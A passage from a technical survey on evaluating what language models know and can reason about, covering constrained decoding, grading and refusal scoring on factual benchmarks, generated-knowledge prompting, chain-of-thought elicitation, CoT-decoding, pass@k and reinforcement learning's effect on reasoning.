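3. At each step, let the model choose only tokens that continue a name in the tree. After a complete name, it can stop or add a separator and start another.

Exact match now works because the model can't write "RATP Group" if the tree contains only the longer name. The separator allows partial credit for questions with several answers. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's answers that are right, recall (*R*) is the share of the right answers that it gives, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If a model gives four answers when asked for Lionel Messi's teams, and three are among the four in the reference, all three measures are 75%.

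The researchers tested this on YAGO-QA, a set of 19,137 questions from the database YAGO, and averaged F1 over 50 relations. They also tried a single tree with 3.6 million names for all the questions:

| Model | No constraint | One tree for all questions | A tree for each relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 29.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary decoding with exact match greatly underestimates what models know. The gain from the large tree supports this, since that tree standardises the names but gives little information about which answer is likely. For the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the large tree accounts for only 3.5 of the 13.7 points gained. The other 10.2 came from limiting the names to those that fit the relation.

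That narrower list can help a model guess. It rules out answers of the wrong type, and a model may pick a name it recognises but would not have recalled. On KAMEL, a set of more specialised questions, F1 for singers' voice types rose from 0% to 45.3%. There are few common voice types, so a model that infers "soprano" from a woman's name could often be right without knowing anything about the singer. Always giving the most common answer scored only 5.1% on YAGO-QA, but that low score doesn't rule out guesses that use clues in the question.

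Individual answers also suggest that the constraint does more than standardise names. For the language of the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni*, the unconstrained model answered "Punjabi", while the constrained model answered "Hindi", which is a different language and the correct answer. For the Washington Square Arch in New York, the answer changed from "marble" to the reference "Tuckahoe marble", though this extra detail may have come from either the model's own knowledge or the list.

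An evaluator could measure the guessing by replacing the subject of each question with a placeholder, as Cao and colleagues did with BERT, and constraining the answers in the same way. Applying answer matching to the unconstrained replies would show how many correct answers strict grading had missed, without giving the model a list of answers. Neither check addresses surface form competition, which affects the model's probabilities before anyone grades an answer.

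### Answers at the wrong level of detail

"Marble" is true but less specific than the reference answer, so graders need a rule for such replies. The best place for that rule is in the question. Calderon and colleagues require every question to specify the expected type of answer and level of detail. If the question were "What type of marble is the arch made of?", "marble" would clearly be insufficient.

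*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds the grade "partially correct". For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8. The grader marks "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. Only fully correct answers count towards accuracy.

Graders need a stated tolerance for numerical answers. OpenAI's SimpleQA (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024) has 4,326 short factual questions, and its grading prompt originally required numbers to match the reference to the last significant figure. Haas, Yona and colleagues found in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) that this rule made the grader reject an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle because the reference was 2,111,578.

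SimpleQA Verified reduces SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and gives an acceptable range for about half of the numerical reference answers. Small counts, up to about 50, require an exact answer. Medium quantities usually have a tolerance of about 1%, and quantities above 10,000 usually have one of about 5%. Adding the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

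### When the model declines to answer

SimpleQA's graders mark each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers "I don't know" and replies that offer several candidates without settling on one, so a model can't gain credit by listing every plausible answer.

How to count these replies depends on what the test is for. Haas and colleagues report accuracy over all questions, accuracy on attempted questions, and the harmonic mean of the two, which they also call F1. With *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *n* not attempted, it simplifies to

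$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

This is a different calculation from the F1 used for YAGO-QA. Two models from 2025 show what it does:

| Model | Attempted | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.3% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3% |

Claude Opus 4's overall accuracy was about half of GPT-4.1's, but this may understate what it knows, because it declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. We can't tell from these results how many of those it would have got right. Its accuracy on them would probably have been below the 54.1% it reached on the questions it answered, since a model is likely to answer the questions it finds easier.

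The F1 score still rewards fairly unlikely guesses. Replacing a refusal with a guess raises it, on average, if the guess has a probability of being right above half the current score. For Claude Opus 4, that is about 14%. The main score in AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers more heavily:

$$\text{Net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + n}$$

Here *p* is the number of partially correct answers. A guess now helps only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

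The instructions can also change how often a model declines to answer. Jackson and colleagues tell models to answer only if they are confident. The research group Epoch AI instead asks for a single best guess. According to its *SimpleQA Verified*, it began doing so in August 2026, with a prompt that starts "This is a guessing game, not a test."

Before this change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI now reports only the share of questions answered correctly.

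Asking a model to guess works well for testing what it knows, because refusals hide knowledge and a blind guess at a name or date is rarely right. A test of whether users can rely on the model should allow refusals and report wrong answers separately from refusals.

### Errors by the grader and in the reference answers

A grader can be inconsistent even when it has the reference answer. To find difficult cases, Haas and colleagues had a model grade each reply ten times at a high temperature, then read the replies with the most varied verdicts. Many of these replies added extra information to a correct answer, gave an approximate number, or politely avoided answering, which the grader sometimes counted as an attempt. They revised the prompt to tell the grader to ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference, and to require that the reply commit to one answer.

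Errors in one direction matter more than occasional mistakes in both. If a grader accepts a share α of the wrong answers and rejects a share β of the right ones, a model with a true accuracy *A* will have a measured accuracy of

$$M = A(1-\beta) + (1-A)\alpha$$

Suppose the true accuracy is 40% and the grader rejects 2% of right answers. If it also accepts 1% of wrong answers, the measured accuracy is 39.8%. If it accepts 20% of them, as a lenient judge might, the measured accuracy is 51.2%. An evaluator can estimate both error rates from a sample graded by people, then solve for the true accuracy. The rates may differ between models, so the sample should include replies from each.

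The questions or reference answers can also be faulty, which no improvement to the grader would fix. At one stage of cleaning SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or reliable sources disagreed. They also corrected some of the references they kept.

### Closed-book scores in 2026

In the comparison by Haas and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, at 55.3%. By December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) was reporting 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have also made large gains on AA-Omniscience, whose questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the best accuracy on that benchmark, at 39%, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, at 4.8.

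In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 39% probably understates the improvement.

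Of the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers under these instructions, but Gemini 4 Carbon was much less likely to give a false one. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% incorrectly. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all replies that are not fully correct, which is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Together with its net score, this implies that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong, and gave partial answers or none to the rest.

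Models may have seen published benchmark questions in training. Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct saw questions from SimpleQA Verified. On AA-Omniscience, net scores for 86 models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign that publication raised scores.

The designers deliberately chose difficult questions, so these percentages don't measure the share of all facts that a model knows. Haas and colleagues, for example, favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. For its Parametric test, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) accepts only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which most models were probably trained on. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to mean that the model failed to recall the fact than that the fact was missing from its training data. Gemini 3 Pro's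 error rate on that test was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

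## Generating supporting knowledge before answering

A model may answer a question incorrectly when asked directly, even if it can state the fact that determines the answer. In knowledge generation, a model first writes such facts from what is stored in its parameters, and the prompt for the question then includes them. The model that writes the facts can be different from the one that answers.

### Self-talk

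Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, had language models ask and answer their own background questions. In one example, the model had to decide which of two graduates, Brett and Ian, found a job less quickly. The researchers supplied question openings such as "What is the purpose of", and the model completed each one five times, producing questions such as "What is the purpose of the internship?" It then completed the matching statement "The purpose of the internship is" ten times, with completions including "to help people find jobs".

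The researchers combined each statement with each option and computed the average negative log-probability per token of the combined text, which is lower for more likely text. They used each option's lowest value across all the statements as its score and chose the option with the lowest score.

The self-talk experiments used small models of the time, such as GPT-2, and the reported results are for the best combination on each benchmark. Self-talk raised accuracy from 63.4% to 69.5% on PIQA and from 50.6% to 58.0% on MC-TACO, which asks about the timing of events. It made almost no difference on WinoGrande and lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 34.0% to 26.9%.

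Shwartz and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge statements that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. The workers considered most of the statements relevant and true, but only 40% of them helpful. The researchers suggest that an unhelpful statement can still contain words that make the right option more likely. The scoring rule may also contribute, because its average includes the statement's tokens and so it can select a statement just for its predictable wording.

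### Generated knowledge prompting

Self-talk needs new question openings for each task, and these limit what the model can write. Liu and colleagues replaced them with examples. Their method, generated knowledge prompting, works as follows:

1. Write a prompt with a short instruction, five example questions that are each followed by a helpful statement, and the new question. The five examples stay the same for the whole benchmark.

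2. Have a model write *M* = 20 statements. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3 with nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the most probable ones that together make up a set share of the probability, here half. A statement ends at a line break or after 64 tokens. Discard empty statements and repeats.

3. Put each statement in front of the question separately. With the question on its own, this gives up to 21 prompts.

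4. Have a second model, or the same one, score every option after every prompt. For each prompt, convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the options.

5. Choose the option with the highest probability under any of the prompts.

With *q*₀ for the question alone and *q*ₘ for the question preceded by statement *m*, the chosen answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \max_{0 \le m \le M} P(a \mid q_m)$$

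The last two steps are candidate scoring, so its requirements and biases still apply. Liu and colleagues used the raw log-likelihood, without correcting for length.

The example statements are meant to supply a step of reasoning and leave the conclusion to the second model. For the question "penguins have [blank] wings", the example is "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." Liu and colleagues advise against "Penguins have two wings" because it states the answer. The first model doesn't always follow this pattern. For a question about how many days a week someone takes the subway to work, one of its statements was that you take it five days a week, which gives the second model an answer.

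### Results, and whose knowledge they measure

The scoring models were T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, and versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on questions like those in the test. The task in NumerSense is to fill in a missing number word. QASC consists of school science questions with eight options, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 consists of claims to judge true or false. The CommonsenseQA results are for its development questions, and the other results are for test questions.

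| Benchmark | Scoring model | Question alone | With generated knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense | T5 | 64.05% | 72.47% |
| CommonsenseQA | T5 | 39.89% | 47.26% |
| QASC | T5 | 44.89% | 55.00% |
| CommonsenseQA | Fine-tuned | 85.18% | 85.34% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Fine-tuned | 70.2% | 73.03% |
| QASC | Fine-tuned | 76.74% | 80.33% |

T5 without fine-tuning gained 7 to 10 percentage points. The fine-tuned models gained less than 4, and on CommonsenseQA almost nothing.

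GPT-3 wrote the statements and T5 chose the answers, so these scores don't measure what either model knows alone. On CommonsenseQA and QASC, the gains came from giving T5 statements from a stronger model. GPT-3 answering directly after a few examples got 71.58% of CommonsenseQA and 66.09% of the QASC development questions right, while T5 with GPT-3's statements got 47.26% and 58.32%.

Testing whether a single model benefits from this method requires the same model to generate the knowledge and answer the question. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way on NumerSense, and its accuracy rose by 9.0 points when it scored the options with its own statements in the prompt. GPT-3 could evidently generate facts that it didn't use when it scored the options directly.

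The statements help only if they come from a fairly capable model. On NumerSense, statements from the largest GPT-3 raised T5's accuracy by 10.5 points, and statements from a version with 6.7 billion parameters raised it by 5.0. Statements from versions with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer made no significant difference.

### What the added text has to contain

A longer prompt might change the answer whatever the added text is about. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the generated knowledge with other kinds of text. These results are for T5 without fine-tuning, on development questions:

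| Text added to the question | NumerSense | CommonsenseQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 39.89% | 48.16% |
| Random sentences from GPT-3 | 68.5% | 21.79% | 49.35% |
| GPT-3's continuations of the question | 70.5% | 42.51% | 55.83% |
| Self-talk statements from GPT-3 | – | 45.37% | – |
| GPT-3's direct answers | 73.0% | 51.84% | 52.48% |
| Generated knowledge | 78.0% | 47.26% | 58.32% |
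| The facts behind each question | – | – | 76.89% |

Random sentences lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA almost to the 20% expected from guessing. The maximum rule probably contributed, since any one of twenty irrelevant sentences can determine the answer if it happens to give one choice a high probability. The fine-tuned model was much less affected. It scored 85.42% with random sentences, slightly more than the 85.34% it reached with generated knowledge, so its tiny gain from knowledge is not evidence that the content helped.

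On QASC, much of the gain didn't depend on asking for knowledge, since letting GPT-3 continue the question raised accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 10.2 for generated knowledge. The continuations may contain relevant facts, but comparing generated knowledge only with the bare question would still overstate the effect of the five examples. The examples made a bigger difference on NumerSense, where continuations raised accuracy by 3.0 points and generated knowledge by 10.5.

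On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3's direct answers helped T5 more than its generated knowledge did, possibly because GPT-3 was much better than T5 at these questions and its answers were good hints. But GPT-3 was also better at QASC, where its answers helped T5 less than its knowledge did. Whether generated facts help more than direct answers therefore depends on the benchmark, so a comparison should include both.

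Self-talk had hurt smaller models on CommonsenseQA, but it helped when GPT-3 wrote the statements and T5 scored the options. This suggests that model size was part of the earlier problem.

The QASC questions come with the facts that their writers used. With those facts in the prompt, T5 still got 23% of the questions wrong, so some errors would remain even if the generated statements were perfect. Generated knowledge closed about a third of the accuracy gap between adding no text and adding these facts. Generated knowledge sometimes helps more than retrieved text. T5 answered 72.47% of the NumerSense test questions correctly with generated knowledge, but only 65.10% with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts.

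### Combining several statements

Twenty statements can point to different answers, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining the results. Liu and colleagues compared the maximum with two alternatives, which add or multiply an option's probabilities across the prompts:

$$s_{\text{max}}(a) = \max_m P(a \mid q_m) \qquad s_{\text{mixture}}(a) = \sum_m P(a \mid q_m) \qquad s_{\text{product}}(a) = \prod_m P(a \mid q_m)$$

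Suppose the question is which planet has the shortest day, and the options are Jupiter (A) and Mercury (B). One generated statement is true and the other is false. The probabilities are invented. The mixture row gives the average, which ranks the options in the same order as the sum.

| Prompt or rule | Jupiter | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| With "Jupiter turns once in about ten hours" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
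| With "Mercury turns once in nine hours" | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Maximum | 0.80 | **0.95** |
| Mixture | **0.52** | 0.48 |
| Product | 0.028 | **0.057** |

The maximum picks Mercury because the false statement produces the most confident answer, and it would still pick Mercury however many prompts gave Jupiter 0.80. The product also picks Mercury, since one very low probability can outweigh several fairly high ones. But if the false statement had left Jupiter with 0.10, the product would have picked Jupiter, by 0.056 to 0.054, while the maximum would still have picked Mercury. The mixture picks Jupiter because each prompt can contribute at most 1 to the sum.

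The maximum was the most accurate rule on the QASC development questions, with 58.32% against 56.26% for the mixture and 55.94% for the product, even though the mixture looks safest in the example above. The maximum has an advantage when only one statement is useful. Suppose a question has two options. The question alone and 19 unhelpful statements each give the right option a probability of 0.40, and one good statement gives it 0.95. The maximum chooses the right option. The mixture gives it an average of 0.43 and chooses the wrong one, as does the product. Liu and colleagues compared the rules on one benchmark with one scoring model, so the ranking could differ on other benchmarks or with other models.

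The maximum rule works well only if the statements that make the model most confident also tend to be good ones. To check this, two experts rated selected statements from NumerSense and QASC. Each statement had changed T5's answer, either from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and the experts didn't know which. They judged 83% of the statements true. Of those that had corrected an answer, they judged 93% helpful.

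Of the statements that had misled the model, the experts judged 39% harmful, 21% helpful and 40% neutral. A harmful statement contradicts the right answer or supports a wrong one, as the false claim about Mercury does. Of these harmful statements, 86% were false. Because most of the misleading statements were not harmful, removing false statements would prevent only some of the errors. The model can also draw the wrong conclusion from a true statement, or become confident for no good reason. Under the maximum rule, one such prompt can change the answer.

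Current models are still vulnerable to misleading text. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took questions that six open-weight models had answered correctly and added a single passage supporting a particular wrong answer. When the passage was false, the models switched to that answer in 75.4% of cases. When it was true but about a different person, place or time, they still switched in 29.3%. The researchers chose these passages to support a wrong answer, so the percentages don't measure how often a model's own statements would mislead it.

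The net change in accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers generated knowledge makes wrong, so an evaluator should count these as well as the wrong answers it corrects.

### Passages, documents and trained generators

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, had models recite a whole passage before giving a free-form answer. They argue that a fact may be easier to recall in the form in which it appeared during training. For example, a student has probably never read that the tenth decimal digit of π is 5, but may be able to recite 3.1415926535 and count the decimal digits.

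In recitation, the prompt gives the model a few example questions with matching passages. The model then writes a passage for the new question and answers the question with that passage in the prompt. It repeats these two steps 20 times, and the most common answer becomes the final one. Choosing the answer this way doesn't require a list of options or token probabilities, so recitation also works with models that return only text.

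On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, recitation raised the exact-match accuracy of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM from 25.76% to 28.70%. PaLM made 20 attempts per question with recitation but only one when answering directly, so part of the gain may come from voting among those attempts. The comparison on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, is fairer. PaLM scored 26.46% with recitation and 23.73% with step-by-step reasoning, using 20 attempts per question for each.

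Sun and colleagues also found that when UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, used recitation on TriviaQA, most failures came from recalling the wrong passages or choosing the wrong final answer. The model answered 53.4% of the questions correctly. For another 21.1%, none of the 20 passages it recited contained the answer. For 19.8%, at least one attempt produced the right answer, but a different answer won the vote. For the remaining 5.7%, a passage contained the answer but the model never gave it.

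In about a quarter of UL2's correct attempts, the recited passage didn't contain the answer, so an evaluator can't assume that a correct answer came from the recited text.

Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate rather than Retrieve*, did without the example passages. They told InstructGPT to write a background document for the question, then asked it to answer using that document. This raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 20.9% to 28.0%, close to the 28.8% that the model reached with results from a Google search. They describe the method as an approximation to a sum over all the documents *d* that the model could write:

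$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d, q)\,P(d \mid q)$$

The basic version replaces the whole sum with a single document, written with greedy decoding. If that document is wrong, no other document can correct it. The mixture rule approximates the same kind of sum with several sampled statements. Later work, including *Evaluating Self-Generated Documents for Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2024), combined generated documents with retrieved ones, which may give better answers but is no longer a closed-book test.

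A model can also learn to write more useful statements. In *Rainier*, Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) first trained a generator with only 0.77 billion parameters to imitate statements from a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The reward was close to +1 if a statement changed a separate model's answer from wrong to right, and close to −1 if it did the reverse.

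On five benchmarks used in its training, Rainier's statements raised the second model's average accuracy from 55.07% to 60.36%, slightly above the 59.54% it reached with GPT-3's statements. On four new benchmarks, the second model scored 41.53% with Rainier's statements and 45.00% with GPT-3's. Rainier's reward depended on the right answers to training questions, so it may have learned facts or habits from them. Its results, like those from trained prompts, therefore don't reliably measure what the model learned in pretraining.

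In *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, Yu, An and Schubert (2024) used a method they call PREP with instruction-tuned models, without examples or further training. They asked a model for information relevant to the question, then copied its reply into the user's message in a new conversation, where a second instance of the same model answered the question.

Three models with 14 to 35 billion parameters each answered 500 CommonsenseQA questions. Average accuracy was 77.67% with PREP, 76.93% with direct questions and 73.20% when the models had to reason step by step. Copying the information into a second message in the same conversation gave only 75.20%, so PREP's use of a new conversation seems to have helped. But its advantage over direct questions was very small, about 11 more correct answers out of 1,500.

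### Is a separate knowledge step still useful?

The large gains from generated knowledge date from 2021 and 2022, and the models that benefited most chose an answer without writing anything first. Many current models write a reasoning trace, in which they can recall useful facts without a separate request. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that facts taken from Gemini 2.5 Flash's own traces still helped the model when its reasoning was switched off. With reasoning on, the model may already have written those facts itself.

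Other recent tests mostly compare direct answers with reasoning in the same reply, so they give only indirect evidence about generating knowledge in a separate step. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on closed-book questions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more than voting over 32 direct answers, but the gains varied between models and benchmarks.

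Reinforcement learning on direct answers helped far more, raising Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 30.15% to 46.39%, even though the researchers had removed test questions about facts in the training set. Before this training, the models could usually produce the same answers within 256 attempts, so most of the facts were already accessible. Asking the models to reason first had drawn out only some of them.

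Asking a model to reason improves its answers only slightly if it already writes a reasoning trace. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The model's score rose by 1.1% on TriviaQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions.

Turning on the reasoning trace has a less predictable effect. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 models with and without it on factual questions. Accuracy rose for 18 models, and the average change was a gain of 2.3 points, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 to a gain of 17.3. Some of the losses may have occurred because models declined to answer more often when they reasoned.

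The kind of text may also matter. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, found that retrieved documents helped instruction-tuned models a little, but often did nothing for reasoning models or made them worse. They then gave reasoning models short descriptions of how to solve similar problems, drawn from a store of 32 million such descriptions. This improved accuracy on mathematics, science and coding by an average of 19.5% compared with no retrieval.

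Those descriptions came from other models' solutions, so the gain can't be credited to knowledge in the tested model. The improvement was 8.9% over a baseline with the same number of attempts but no retrieved text, so roughly half of the original gain came from sampling more solutions and selecting among them. Evaluators who add a knowledge step to a current model should therefore give the direct method the same number of attempts, and use the same model to write the statements and to answer.

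## Drawing out reasoning the pretrained model already has

Generating facts first helps when a model fails to use knowledge it has. Some questions instead supply all the necessary information but require several steps of calculation or deduction. A base model may be able to carry out those steps and still fail a test that scores its answer immediately after the question.

### Why an immediate answer can miss a skill

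A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, because each token passes through every layer once. When an evaluator scores an answer immediately after the question, the model has to work out the answer within those layers. If the model writes out its working first, the computation for later tokens can build on the intermediate results.

GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, includes one about Kylar, who wants to buy 16 glasses. One glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. To give "64" a high probability straight after the question, the model has to find the lower price, both subtotals and their sum without writing any of them down. In writing, the steps are:

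1. The cheaper glasses cost 0.6 × $5 = $3 each.
2. Eight glasses at full price cost 8 × $5 = $40.
3. Eight cheaper glasses cost 8 × $3 = $24.
4. The total is $40 + $24 = $64.

Each step needs only one operation on numbers that are already in the text.

As with generated documents, the probability that a model gives a particular answer is a sum over every reasoning trace it could write first, including no trace. Scoring the answer immediately measures only the case with no trace. Suppose a model answers a certain problem without a trace 95% of the time and is right in 10% of those cases. The other 5% of the time, it writes a trace first and is right in 90% of those cases. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14%. An evaluator who gets the model to write a trace every time would measure 90% with the same parameters.

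Extra tokens can also help just by giving the model more computation. *Thinking to Recall* replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with repetitions of "Let me think.", and the model still did better than with no trace, though not as well as with its own.

### Asking for the steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked solutions in the prompt. Given eight worked solutions, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, beating a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on the task and a second model to check its solutions.

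Worked solutions may teach the model a method as well as prompt it to use one it already has. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left them out and added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. This sentence improved results on arithmetic, symbolic tasks such as tracking a coin through a series of flips, and logic puzzles about dates and shuffled objects. Since it contains no method for any of these tasks, the gains are better evidence that the model already had the skills than gains from worked solutions would be.

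### Reasoning behind the less likely first tokens

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, removed even that sentence. Their method, CoT-decoding, changes only how the software picks tokens:

1. Give the model the question in the plain form "Q: … A:".
2. Take the ten most likely first tokens and start a separate reply with each.
3. Continue each reply with greedy decoding.
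4. Find the final answer in each reply and compute the model's confidence in it.
5. Choose the reply with the highest confidence.

Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t \in a}\left[p(x_t^1) - p(x_t^2)\right]$$

Wang and Zhou list five of the replies that the largest PaLM-2 base model gave to the problem about the glasses:

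| Rank of first token | Reply | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.058 |
| 3 | A sentence giving $60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | A sentence giving $60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | Working, then $64 | 0.994 |

Greedy decoding gives the wrong answer, and so would a majority vote among these replies. The only reply that shows its working is right, and its confidence is far higher than the other four confidences combined. The same happened with the question of whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. The most likely reply was "odd", with a confidence of 0.117, while a reply that first gave the year, 1964, and then answered "even" had a confidence of 0.949.

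CoT-decoding raised accuracy on GSM8K considerably for both of these base models:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote over 10 sampled replies | CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| PaLM-2 Large | 34.8% | 40.6% | 63.2% |

The middle column shows that the gain doesn't come from making ten attempts alone. Ordinary sampling helped little because the models strongly favoured answering directly, so most samples started the same way. The instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8%, only slightly more than the base model with CoT-decoding.

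The rule for selecting a reply also affects accuracy. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, choosing the reply with the highest log-likelihood gave PaLM-2 Large 37% accuracy, less than greedy decoding's 44%. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens gave 51%, and the confidence measure gave 72%. Raw log-likelihood probably did poorly because it is usually higher for short answers.

The procedure never uses the correct answer, so its gains can't come from selecting replies that happen to be right. But Wang and Zhou found fewer natural reasoning paths on complex artificial tasks, where they think worked examples do teach the model what to do. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) later used a more elaborate procedure that favours replies with a high overall probability. It made a base model, without further training, about as accurate in a single attempt as one trained with reinforcement learning,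 and sometimes more accurate.

### Where written reasoning helps

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,218 comparisons, drawn from 110 papers, of step-by-step reasoning with direct answering. Reasoning raised the average score by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8, although reasoning took more computation than answering directly.

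Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K but were almost zero on CommonsenseQA, PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC. As much as 95% of the improvement on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning, such as turning a problem into equations, from carrying out the plan. Written reasoning mainly helped models carry out the plan, but using a program to solve the model's equations worked even better. A model may therefore set up a problem correctly and still get the final answer wrong. An evaluator can check for this by solving the model's equations separately.

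Reasoning can help newer models with more than mathematics. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, longer worked examples generally improve base models' scores on the mathematics set MATH-500. *Thinking to Recall* found that reasoning also helped Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 answer questions about single facts, which need no calculation. An evaluator testing a recent model therefore can't assume that a direct answer is enough just because a question involves no mathematics.

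### Success over many attempts

A base model may reason correctly in only a few of its replies. Evaluators measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual way to estimate it. The evaluator samples *n* replies to a problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the correct ones, *c*:

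$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* replies that contain no correct one. With 2 correct replies out of 100, pass@k is 0.02 at *k* = 1, 0.19 at *k* = 10 and 0.75 at *k* = 50. A benchmark's score is the average pass@k over its problems.

Computing 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ from the observed success rate gives estimates that are too low on average. In the example, it gives 0.64 at *k* = 50.

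Sampling many replies suits base models, whose answers vary a lot and often have formatting errors. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* uses pass@k without worked examples on harder problems, because examples can limit how long the model reasons.

A high pass@k doesn't mean the model is useful, since a user would still have to find the correct reply among the wrong ones. It may not show reasoning skill either, because more attempts give the model more chances to guess correctly. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random has a 0.1% chance of being right on each try, but its pass@1024 is 64%. Lucky guesses raise pass@k much less on programming tasks, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

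### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning?

Developers now train many models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. We can learn a good deal about pretraining from the trained model's score if this training only brings forward solutions that the base model could already produce, but less if it creates new skills.

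Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained one could.

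They also measured the log-likelihood per token of the trained model's solutions under the base model, and found that these solutions were similar to the ones the base model was most likely to write. That test covered only two problems, but Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern for factual recall. In contrast, training on solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k above the base model's throughout.

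Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning more likely without adding new reasoning. Critics have questioned the measure, the length of training and the statistics.

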